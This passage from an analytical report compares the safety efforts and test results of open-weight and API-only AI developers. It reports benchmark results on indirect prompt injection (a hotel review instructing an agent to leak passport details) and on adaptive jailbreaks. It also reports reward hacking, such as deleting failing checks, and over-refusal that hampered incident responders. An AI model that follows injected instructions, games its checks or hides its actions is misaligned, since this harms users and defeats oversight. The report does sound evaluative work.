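A lack of control can also protect a developer. If an API-only developer sees a customer planning an attack and does nothing, its records may be evidence that it was careless, whereas an open-weight developer would not have seen the plan.

Enforcement has had little time to settle the dispute. The Commission gained its power to fine providers only two months ago, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. The AI Frontiers commentary cites no court judgment against an AI developer over a downloaded general-purpose model. Its closest examples are the piracy and money-laundering cases.

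If the commentary is right about liability, the moral-hazard argument is much weaker. A developer that expected to pay for misuse it could not prevent after release would have good reason to test more beforehand, or to keep the weights private. The commentary warns of the second outcome. Fewer capable models would then be open, but the open ones would not necessarily be less safe.

### Reputation and customers

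Bad publicity can hurt an open-weight developer even when it has no contract with its model's users. US legislators reacted with alarm to the open releases of Meta's Llama 1 and DeepSeek R1, according to AI Frontiers, and Congress has repeatedly considered bills to restrict open models. Meta has since cited "novel safety concerns" as a reason for withholding its most capable models. It may also have had commercial reasons, but the statement suggests it saw some risk to itself in releasing them.

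A developer is blamed less directly once other people have altered its model. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy does not name the model or its developer, so his readers would not know which company to avoid. With a hosted service, the developer's name is normally on the website or the bill.

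In 2025 AI Frontiers counted more than 140,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. When one of them causes harm, the public might blame the original developer, the person who altered it, the company that used it or open models in general. If the public blames open models in general, careful open-weight developers would suffer some of the reputational damage caused by careless ones, and each developer would have less reason to improve its own standards.

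An open-weight developer that also runs a hosted service can lose customers when its model causes harm, but the effect depends on how much of the harm happens on the service. Suppose the developer bears 60% of the cost of harm on its service and 10% of the cost of harm from downloaded copies. If half of all ordinary mistakes happen on the service, the developer bears 35% of the cost of those mistakes. Someone planning a crime would probably prefer a copy without monitoring, so perhaps only one in 20 cases of deliberate misuse would happen on the service. The developer would then bear 12.5% of the cost of misuse. With these invented figures, hosting gives the developer a much stronger incentive to prevent ordinary mistakes than to prevent deliberate misuse.

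A developer's income from hosting is also less secure when the weights are public. Another company can offer the same model at a lower price, so customers who dislike the developer's service can leave and keep using the model. A developer that earns little from hosting has little to lose from a scandal, but a company with large sales of other products may care a great deal about its reputation even if it earns nothing from its models.

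### One attack through each kind of release

Suppose a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital group's computers. The attack costs the hospitals $40 million but injures nobody. In one version, he uses the model through the developer's API. In the other, he downloads the weights and removes the model's refusals before using it.

| | Through the API | With a modified download |
|---|---|---|
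| Who learns of it | The developer may notice suspicious requests; police can ask for its records | The developer may hear from police or the news, or never |
| Who can stop the criminal | The developer can close his account; police can arrest him | Only police, or the hospitals' own defences |
| Who can stop others | The developer can block similar requests | The developer can improve its next model; hosting sites can remove the altered copy |
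| What the hospitals can prove | Records may show what the model did and whether the developer ignored warnings | They must identify the model and show that the original developer's carelessness mattered |

Neither version would be a critical safety incident in California, because the damage is far below $1 billion and a person directed the attack. Even an attack that caused $2 billion of damage would count as a catastrophic cyberattack under the law only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight. The developer would then have 15 days after discovering the attack to report it, under either kind of release.

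The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property. The provider of a systemic-risk model would probably have to report the attack if it was carried out through the provider's API. It is less clear whether the provider must report harm from a copy that someone else altered, and the provider would have to learn of the attack first.

The criminal should pay for the damage, but he may have no money or never be caught, so the hospitals might sue the developer. Suppose that in the API version there is an 80% chance that they can link the attack to the model, a 25% chance that their claim then succeeds, and an award of half the loss, or $20 million. The developer's expected payment is 80% × 25% × $20 million, which is $4 million. If it also expects to lose $2 million in business, it bears $6 million, or 15% of the $40 million in damage.

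With the modified download, the hospitals might have only a 30% chance of identifying the model and a 10% chance of winning if they do. The developer's expected payment would then be $0.6 million. Adding $0.4 million in lost business brings its cost to $1 million, or 2.5% of the damage. The hospitals, their insurers and perhaps the criminal bear the other $39 million, compared with $34 million in the API version.

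On these figures, the open-weight developer bears a sixth as much of the downstream cost as the API-only one, but neither bears much. Different legal rules could narrow or reverse the gap. If courts decided that it was careless to publish a model with safeguards that are so easy to remove, the hospitals' chance of winning might rise from 10% to 40%. The open-weight developer's expected cost would then be $2.8 million, still less than half of the API-only developer's $6 million. If police also recovered the criminal's computer, and the chance of identifying the model rose to 80%, the open-weight developer's expected cost would be $6.8 million, more than the API-only developer's.

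## What developers test and publish before release

Outsiders judge a developer's safety effort mainly by its published technical reports, test results and safety frameworks (policies on which dangers the developer will look for and how it will respond). On this evidence, API-only developers do more safety work than open-weight developers. But three large American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) account for most of the gap. The open-weight developers in the main comparison are all Chinese or French, so readers can't tell from the documents whether publishing the weights caused the difference.

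### Tests designed for open weights

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices for open-weight models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They argue that existing practices, mostly designed for closed models, miss some of the risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four practices, and most met none.

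The review covers no API-only models, so it shows how far open-weight developers fall short of a standard but doesn't compare them with API-only developers. Because the standard is meant for open weights, a developer could run every test that an API-only rival runs and still do badly. Counting families also gives equal weight to a model used by millions of people and one that hardly anyone downloads.

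The result counts against the view that releasing open weights makes developers more careful. If developers worked harder before release because they couldn't take a model back, the extra work should appear in tests designed for open weights.

An earlier count of published safeguards supports the same conclusion. Casper and colleagues looked for five safeguards in the technical reports for the most downloaded model from each of ten organisations. These were the organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, as of 15 October 2025, that had released a general-purpose model that year. The table shows the two safeguards that at least one report mentioned.

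| Model family | Developer | Country | Choosing training data for safety | Tests of modified copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | US | Dedicated section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | US | Paragraph | Separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | NVIDIA | US | Paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | US | Paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | US | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
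| Qwen3 | Alibaba | China | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | China | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | China | No mention | No mention |
| LLaDA-8B | GSAI-ML, a university group | China | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE Deep | LG AI Research | South Korea | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten reports mentioned training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages, or ways to trace where copies end up. Casper and colleagues also checked the reports for six image and video generators, which they chose because people often use such models for deepfakes. Two briefly mentioned choosing data for safety, and none mentioned any of the other four safeguards.

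Casper and colleagues deliberately left out of the table measures that API-only developers also use, such as ordinary safety training, tests that only send the model prompts, and content filters. A developer with "no mention" in every column may therefore still have done a lot of conventional safety work. The entries also record how much a developer wrote, not how well it did the work, so the table doesn't rank developers by how careful they are. Some of the passages on data describe examples used in later safety training, whereas the filtering that has best withstood retraining removes dangerous documents before the main training starts.

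Casper and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gaps: developers don't use these safeguards, they use them without writing about them, or the methods aren't good enough yet. The last reason is convincing for tamper-resistant training, since no known method works well. It is less convincing for tests of modified copies, because OpenAI has shown that a developer can run them. Google, Microsoft and Alibaba have the staff for a thorough test, though a university group might not.

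All five American reports mention choosing data for safety, but only one of the five Asian reports does. The method of release can't explain that difference, because all ten organisations publish weights. Organisation size might explain part of it, though LG and Alibaba are large companies too. Ten reports are too few to separate the effects of country, size and local publication habits.

The staged releases of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 show that practice has changed somewhat since October 2025. But Paskov and colleagues, whose review runs six months later than Casper and colleagues' table, still found that most model families met none of the review's four practices. Casper worked on both, so they are not fully independent judgements of good practice.

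### What Z.ai reported about GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Z.ai published coding results and said the model was roughly between two recent Anthropic models in ability. It reported no results on the model's hacking ability, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads.

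CAISI ran its own tests and found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. Z.ai had therefore released the weights of a model that was nearly as good at hacking as the best models of early 2026, without publishing any test results on that ability.

Z.ai may have tested for hacking without publishing the results. Two months later, it published a hacking score for GLM-5.3 and delayed releasing that model's weights. It may have done so because GLM-5.3 was much more capable, because government testers had begun to examine Z.ai's models, or because it had changed its policy.

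A lack of money is only a partial excuse. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, which is small for a leading AI developer. But the company was worth $7 billion when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, so it could probably have raised the money for a set of hacking tests.

Open weights made it easier for CAISI to test GLM-5.2 independently. It downloaded the model from Hugging Face, ran it on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, CAISI needed versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public can't get.

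However, CAISI's assessment is dated 8 July, three weeks after the model became available to download, so the findings came too late to affect its release. CAISI also didn't test copies modified to remove refusals, so its work doesn't replace the tests of modified copies missing from most of the reports in Casper and colleagues' table.

### Scores for nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers both open-weight and API-only developers. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts each graded the developers in up to six areas, from F (0) to A+ (4.3). A developer's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

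The table gives overall scores from this edition and the previous one, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), along with three of the area grades from July 2026. "Risk assessment" covers how a developer tests its current leading models, including tests for dangerous abilities and the access it gives outside testers. "Current harms" covers results on safety benchmarks, known incidents, privacy and military use.

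| Developer | Main models | Overall, Dec 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | API-only | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI (US) | API-only; gpt-oss is open | 2.31 | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind (US-owned) | API-only; Gemma is open | 2.08 | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta (US) | Open in 2025 (Llama 4); API-only by mid-2026 (Muse Spark) | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
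| Z.ai (China) | Mainly open | 1.12 | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Mainly open | 0.98 | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI (US) | API-only; Grok 1 is open | 1.17 | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | Mainly open | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral (France) | Mainly open | Not scored | 0.33 | F | F | F |

In July 2026 the four developers that clearly keep their main models API-only averaged 1.90, and the four that mainly publish weights averaged 0.64. The groups overlap, because xAI scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba. Meta is hard to place because it changed how it releases models between the two editions. The next table shows how far the API-only average exceeds the open-weight average, depending on where Meta is counted.

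| Where Meta is counted | Gap with all the other developers | Gap without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 1.26 | 0.01 |
| API-only | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| Open-weight | 1.13 | −0.12 |

Without the three top scorers, the gap in overall scores nearly disappears or reverses. But xAI is then the only API-only developer left if Meta is excluded or counted as open-weight, and xAI's score is unstable. In December 2025 xAI scored slightly higher than Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. By July it had lost half a point and fallen below two of them. Between those dates, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert joined the panel.

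xAI's overall score was low partly because it got an F for current harms, where the experts cited reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of children. In risk assessment, the area closest to pre-release testing, xAI got a D− and all four open-weight developers got an F. If we convert the letters to numbers and leave Meta out, API-only developers lead by 1.9 points in risk assessment. Leaving out the three leaders as well reduces the lead to 0.7 points, about a third of the original gap, and that remaining lead depends on xAI's D−.

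The three leaders' own testing was far from complete. None of the nine developers had run a human uplift trial on the models under review. In such a trial, researchers compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute, with and without the model's help. Almost none had an independent expert check its internal tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their outside testers, which limits those testers' independence.

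But the leading API-only developers did report testing "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse. Such a version is close to what a user gets by stripping the refusals from downloaded weights, although someone seeking to misuse the model could also train it on dangerous material. These tests would be especially useful for open-weight models, but nine of the ten open-weight reports that Casper and colleagues read mentioned no tests of modified copies.

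### Other reasons for the gap

Differences between countries could explain much of the gap in scores. Every developer in the index that clearly keeps its main models API-only belongs to an American company, and every one that mainly publishes weights is Chinese or French, except Meta. Meta scored 1.10 in December 2025, when its leading model was the open-weight Llama 4. That was close to Z.ai and DeepSeek and about half of Google DeepMind's score, so being rich and American wasn't enough for a high score. Keeping the weights private wasn't enough either, since xAI scored only 1.17 with API-only models.

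Meta's score rose by 0.22 between the two editions, while the score of every other developer that was in both editions fell. The rise coincided with Meta's move to an API-only leading model, which fits the moral-hazard view. But over the same period, Meta also improved its safety framework, ran more tests and faced new state laws on frontier models, so the move to API-only release is only one possible cause.

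Z.ai's lag of about six months in capability explains little of the gap between its score and the leaders'. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. The three leaders scored between 2.08 and 2.67 that month, while Z.ai scored 0.88 in July 2026.

A few features of the index favour API-only developers, including an indicator for safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. For this indicator, the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) records "no tamper-resistant safeguards" for Llama 4, Gemma and Grok 1. Any developer that publishes weights will do badly on it, however careful the developer is. But the effect on the overall score is small. If the experts had weighted the nine indicators for current harms equally, this one could have changed a developer's overall score by at most 0.08, and the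 gap between the groups is more than 1.

Openness with the institute itself matters more. The institute sent every developer a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and counted a reply in the developer's favour. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. A company that tested carefully but ignored the survey could therefore score lower than its work deserved.

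The index covers more than pre-release testing, including protection for whistleblowers, policy lobbying and plans for controlling AI systems that exceed human abilities. A developer that considers such systems far-fetched will lose points even if it tests its current models well. The risk-assessment grades are therefore a better guide to pre-release effort than the overall scores.

### Published safety frameworks

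The two groups differ more in whether they publish safety frameworks than in their test results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found none from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, though it gave some of them a little credit for signing general safety commitments or having dedicated safety teams. Z.ai did, however, help write the recommendations on open-weight models by Tse and colleagues, described earlier.

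A typical framework lists dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing it. The experts preferred Anthropic's framework for its detailed definitions and plans for outside review. They credited Meta with strong analysis of how people might cause harm but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate.

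The five companies with frameworks are the five American ones, so country could again explain the difference. They also have different legal duties from some of the other companies. For example, Z.ai's 2025 revenue was about a fifth of California's threshold for requiring a framework. The institute observes that the five companies published or updated their frameworks as deadlines in American and European law approached. Some of them might have published less without those laws.

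We also learn little from a published framework unless the developer shows that it was applied. *Beyond the Binary* reports that Meta released a new series of open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment of them against its own framework, although the framework didn't promise that Meta would publish one. The report also found that Mistral had published only a policy for moderating user inputs, and no tests of the model's abilities.

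SaferAI, a French non-profit, also rates safety frameworks. Its ratings are only a partly independent check on the index, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this area, although the institute's own experts did the scoring.

### Tests that stay private

A developer can run a test and publish nothing about it. If an API-only developer and an open-weight developer each ran ten safety tests, but the first published eight results and the second published three, the first would appear from its publications to do more than twice as much testing.

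Regulation could lead to such a difference in what developers publish. Many open-source models are exempt from the EU's documentation rules, and Chinese developers may direct their safety work towards regulators rather than the public. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation to help them allow for this, and it attributes the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to China's rules rather than to the companies' own initiative.

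Developers may also omit test results because anyone who downloads the model can run the tests. This is a poor reason when the model is powerful, because outsiders can't start testing until the weights are public. In the United States, a lack of outside testing may also be partly due to the government's apparent decision to exclude open-weight models from its voluntary review, a decision MacCarthy criticises.

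Still, private testing probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Tests for dangerous abilities are expensive, and a developer that gets a reassuring result has good reason to publish it, especially when legislators are considering restrictions on open weights. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's coding scores. When a developer publishes flattering results but none on hacking, the more likely explanations are that it didn't test for hacking, tested only lightly, or preferred not to reveal what it found.

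Some open-weight developers describe more safety work. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI start-up Thinking Machines, says the company tests its models thoroughly, releases them in stages and supports people who defend against misuse. It gives the irreversibility of release as a reason for this care, which fits the view that open release makes developers more careful. But this is the company's own account, and the institute's index doesn't cover Thinking Machines.

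API-only developers keep important work private too. The institute couldn't compare how well companies protect their weights against theft, because companies rarely disclose their spending on security. It also had to assume that official reports were truthful, and outsiders can check fewer of the claims in them when they can't download the model.

### Tests that change no decision

A long list of test results can also make a developer look more careful than it is. Testing before release prevents harm only if a bad result can lead the developer to fix, delay or withhold the model. The test described earlier looked for a flaw that had a 10% chance of being present and could cause 1,000 units of harm. If the developer always fixes the flaw when the test finds it, the test prevents 100 units of harm on average. If executives overrule half of the warnings, the test prevents only 50, but the published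 results may look the same.

Publishing a safety framework doesn't guarantee that a developer will act on it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are among the five companies with published frameworks. OpenAI's framework lets its leaders override the internal group that advises on safety. The institute's experts couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release. xAI has no procedure that links a model's test results to the decision to release it.

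Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also softened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. All four keep their main models API-only, so publishing the weights can't be the reason for this change, and competition is a more likely one.

OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after the company's staff had been using the model widely for some time. The testers' findings could still affect the public release, but they came too late to reduce the risks of that internal use. OpenAI is the only one of the nine companies to disclose this order of events, so it looks worse than those that said nothing.

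Good test results reveal less about how careful a developer is than bad results do. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b stayed below its "High" danger level even after adversarial fine-tuning, and published the weights. We can't tell from the documents whether a worse result would have stopped the release.

The best evidence that tests matter is a developer changing a release because of the results. Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws, and instead of releasing Mythos to the general public, it first offered them a successor with added safeguards. An open-weight developer with a similar finding would have to retrain the model, delay it or withhold the weights, any of which may be more burdensome than adding a filter. When Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, outsiders didn't know what result, if any, would have led it to withhold the weights.

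## How open-weight and API-only models behave in independent tests

Outsiders can give open-weight and API-only models the same tasks and compare what the models do, without relying on developers' own documents. In most such tests, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have behaved more safely than open-weight ones. Other API-only models, especially xAI's, have often done no better than open-weight models and sometimes worse.

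### Dangerous requests

In August 2026 SaferAI, the non-profit that rates safety frameworks, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology useful for both legitimate research and attacks). GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, an API-only model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its ability to do such tasks, so Z.ai had little reason to think it was too weak to need safeguards.

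Open weights alone can't explain this result, because SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own API. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, but nobody had altered the model in this test, and Z.ai could have added filters to block the requests. Either it ran no such filters or they blocked none of the tasks.

Neglect of a hosted service would normally point to carelessness or a lack of money, but open release could also weaken a developer's effort there, because publishing the weights makes a filter less useful. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a hosted model and a filter would block them all. If the weights are public and 70 of them download the model instead, the filter prevents only 30 cases of misuse, although it costs as much to run and annoys as many legitimate customers. The filter would still keep the other 70 attacks off the developer's own computers, which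 gives a company that fears lawsuits or bad publicity some reason to run one.

SaferAI's test can't distinguish between these explanations, and one model from each side is too few to represent either group. Anthropic had the highest overall score in the Future of Life Institute's index, so Claude is an unusually demanding comparison. Results also depend on the choice of tasks. CAISI ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 and found the model's safeguards mixed. But some other open-weight developers besides Z.ai also release models that seldom refuse. UK AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests of recent open-weight models, though DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused.

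### Hidden instructions

Many safety failures involve no malicious user. Companies increasingly use AI models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. An agent can do harm because a stranger has tricked it or because it cheats at its task. Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, measures both problems in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of test results launched in December 2026.

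The test for trickery checks whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, which is called indirect prompt injection. For example, a travel assistant might read a hotel review containing an instruction to send the customer's passport details to a stranger. The agent fails if it follows the instruction. Gray Swan measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

iAfrica reported that Google's API-only Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Open-weight models were generally more vulnerable, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

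These percentages depend heavily on the number of attacks. If attacks were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 94.3% success rate within 15 attacks would mean that about 17% of single attacks succeeded. The single-attack rate for Gemini 4 Argon would be about 0.16%.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent did the harmful thing and its final answer also met a further condition, such as hiding what it had done from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the highest rate, and on the same assumptions as before, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once 74% of the time.

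OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the competition, together with CAISI and UK AISI. Gray Swan uses what it learns from such competitions to build its benchmarks, so developers that work with the company may have had more chance to prepare their models for the kinds of attack in the tracker. Taking part is a form of safety effort, but it could make those developers' models look safer than they would be against unfamiliar attacks.

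### Cheating at the task

The tracker's other main test of agents measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, a model asked to fix software until it passes a set of checks might delete the checks that fail, so the programmer sees a perfect score even though the software is still broken.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8% across 25 scenarios, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan (2026) gives rates of 0.7% to 9.5% for the OpenAI and Anthropic models named in its announcement. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the rates of two API-only models, xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), as even higher.

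If that is right, OpenAI's best model differed more from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash than from any of those open-weight models. Google also had the best results on prompt injection, with different models, so a developer's success on one problem is a poor guide to its success on another. Twenty-five scenarios is also a small sample. Running each one many times would give Gray Swan a more precise rate, but would not show how a model behaves in other situations.

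Nvidia and Gray Swan together developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker, which includes Nvidia's open-weight models. These 12 cover computer security, data protection, harmful content, bias and how models interact with people. Gray Swan lists them separately from the tests for prompt injection and reward hacking, on which Nvidia's models did badly, so there is no sign that Nvidia's involvement improved those results. An average of all 17 benchmarks would be harder to interpret, because Nvidia helped design most of them. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and has full control over what it publishes, but it also sells private testing to AI developers, which gives it some commercial interest in good relations with them.

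Both kinds of failure mainly harm people who use the model as the developer intended and don't want to remove its safeguards. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, points out that a company running its own copy of an open-weight model wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default. So the ease of removing safeguards can't explain why a developer would neglect these failures. The remaining explanations are that the developer bears little of the losses, or that it lacks money or skill. Nvidia is one of the richest companies in the world, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for Nemotron's result.

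### Broader safety tests

Comparisons that cover more kinds of harm also show an average gap between the groups and a large overlap. Stanford University's HELM Safety combines five public tests. HarmBench consists of harmful requests that a model should refuse. XSTest includes harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, and a model loses points for refusing those. The other three cover simple harmful requests, human-written hostile conversations, and social bias.

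The table shows scores out of 1 that the Future of Life Institute recorded in November 2025 in its *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025).

| Model | Release | Average of five tests | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | API-only | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | API-only | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | API-only | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Open-weight | 0.91 | 0.66 |
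| R1 (DeepSeek) | Open-weight | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 (xAI) | API-only | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Across the five tests, the API-only models averaged 0.93 and the open-weight models 0.89. Most of the differences between models come from HarmBench, because every model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well, although Google did much more safety work that outsiders could see. Google DeepMind's overall score in the institute's index a month later was nearly twice Meta's.

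*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes results for two models from large Chinese companies, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-VL and ByteDance's API-only Doubao 1.8. This allows a comparison within one country. The table gives their text results as percentages, with higher scores meaning safer. "Rules" measures how well the answers followed regulations and guidelines such as the EU's AI Act.

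| Model | Release | Standard tests | Under attack | 18 languages | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | API-only | 91.6 | 54.3 | 77.5 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | API-only | 88.1 | 41.2 | 67.0 | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | Open-weight | 80.2 | 33.4 | 64.0 | 77.1 |
| Doubao 1.8 | API-only | 82.1 | 31.4 | 51.8 | 64.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | API-only | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 | 46.0 |

Qwen3-VL did better than Doubao on three of the four measures and better than Grok on three. When Ma and colleagues attacked the models with combinations of text and images, Qwen3-VL scored 78.9%, second to GPT-5.2 (97.2%) and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (75.4%), Grok (68.3%) and Doubao (58.7%). These results count against the idea that open-weight models behave worse regardless of who makes them, but one pair of Chinese developers is too few to settle the question.

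Qwen3-VL's weakest area was social bias, where it scored only 45% on a standard test, according to the project page, XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*. The page also lists a worst-case safety rate of 82% for GPT-5.2 under attack, well above the 54.3% in the written report. A worst-case score should not be higher than a general one, so the two figures must come from different calculations or different versions of the study. The attack column is therefore less trustworthy than the others.

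### Attacks that adapt to the model

Developers can train their models on well-known tests, so a high score may partly reflect that training. The cloud company Ubicloud commissioned Superagent, an AI security company, to look for weaknesses that fixed tests miss, and published the study as *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (Ubicloud, 2026).

Superagent first ran public tests on Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models. The tests covered harmful requests, attempts to get past refusals, prompt injection, protection of private data, and whether the model kept to the facts in a source. Superagent then used an AI agent, always running on GLM-5.2, to invent attacks on each model. The agent started with the areas where that model had done worst and changed its approach when an attack failed. Superagent counted an attack as successful only if it worked again on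 a second run and passed a review for false alarms.

| Model | Release | Score on public tests, out of 100 | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | API-only | 95.0 | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open-weight | 93.8 | 27 of 64 (42%) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open-weight | 93.6 | 31 of 63 (49%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open-weight | 78.9 | 40 of 63 (63%) |

Kimi and Nemotron did almost as well as Claude on the public tests but failed more than four times as often under adaptive attack. We would expect this pattern if developers were careful mainly about the faults that outsiders routinely check for, much as lenders were in Keys and colleagues' account of the mortgage market. If that is the cause, outside inspection is less likely to keep open-weight developers careful unless inspectors go beyond the usual tests.

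The difference between 10% and 42% is hard to attribute to chance, but the study's design may have exaggerated it. The agent chose different attacks for each model, so Claude and the other models did not face the same test. The team also used Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models tested, to help run the study and write it up.

Many of the failures appeared only in the model's reasoning, the working notes it produces before an answer. Superagent counted these even when the final answer was a refusal. This is fair if users can read the reasoning, but a developer could score better by showing less of it, without making the model any safer.

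Superagent thinks most of the gap comes from protections around Claude rather than from the model itself, but it did not test this. The explanation fits Nemotron best, because Superagent used that model through Together, a third-party hosting service where Nvidia did not control the filters. It fits DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 less well, because Superagent reached them through their developers' own services, which could have had similar protections. Moonshot's service did block three requests before they reached Kimi, and Superagent left these out of the scores.

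Closed models have also been jailbroken, meaning that people have got past their safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that two of the four closed models tested were jailbroken, at an estimated cost of under $300 each, and the other two were not.

### Why behaviour is an imperfect sign of effort

Models can behave very differently even when their developers put the same effort into safety, partly because the models differ in ability. A weak model may do little harm because it fails at harmful tasks, while a stronger one may be better at detecting that a request is dangerous or that an instruction in an email did not come from its user. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so a test that compares the newest model from each side measures differences in ability as well as in safety effort.

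A model that attempts a harmful task may still fail at it. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, but Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that it solved nothing in two sets of long, difficult hacking challenges. It often completed the early stages of an attack but failed to finish it. Counting refusals doesn't measure this limit on the harm the model could do.

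A model's refusals can also hinder people responding to an attack. After American models' safeguards hampered Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company turned to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GLM-5.2's readiness to handle hacking tasks, which counted against it in SaferAI's test, was useful to the victim of a real attack.

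A test that uses only harmful requests can rank the worse model first. In a hypothetical test, two models each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 legitimate questions about computer security. Model X refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 40 of the legitimate questions, while Model Y refuses 90 and 2. On the harmful requests alone, X would rank first. But a developer can get a result like X's by training the model to refuse anything that mentions hacking, which takes less work than teaching it to tell harmful requests from legitimate ones. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), which grades models on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, therefore includes a separate check for refusals of legitimate security questions.

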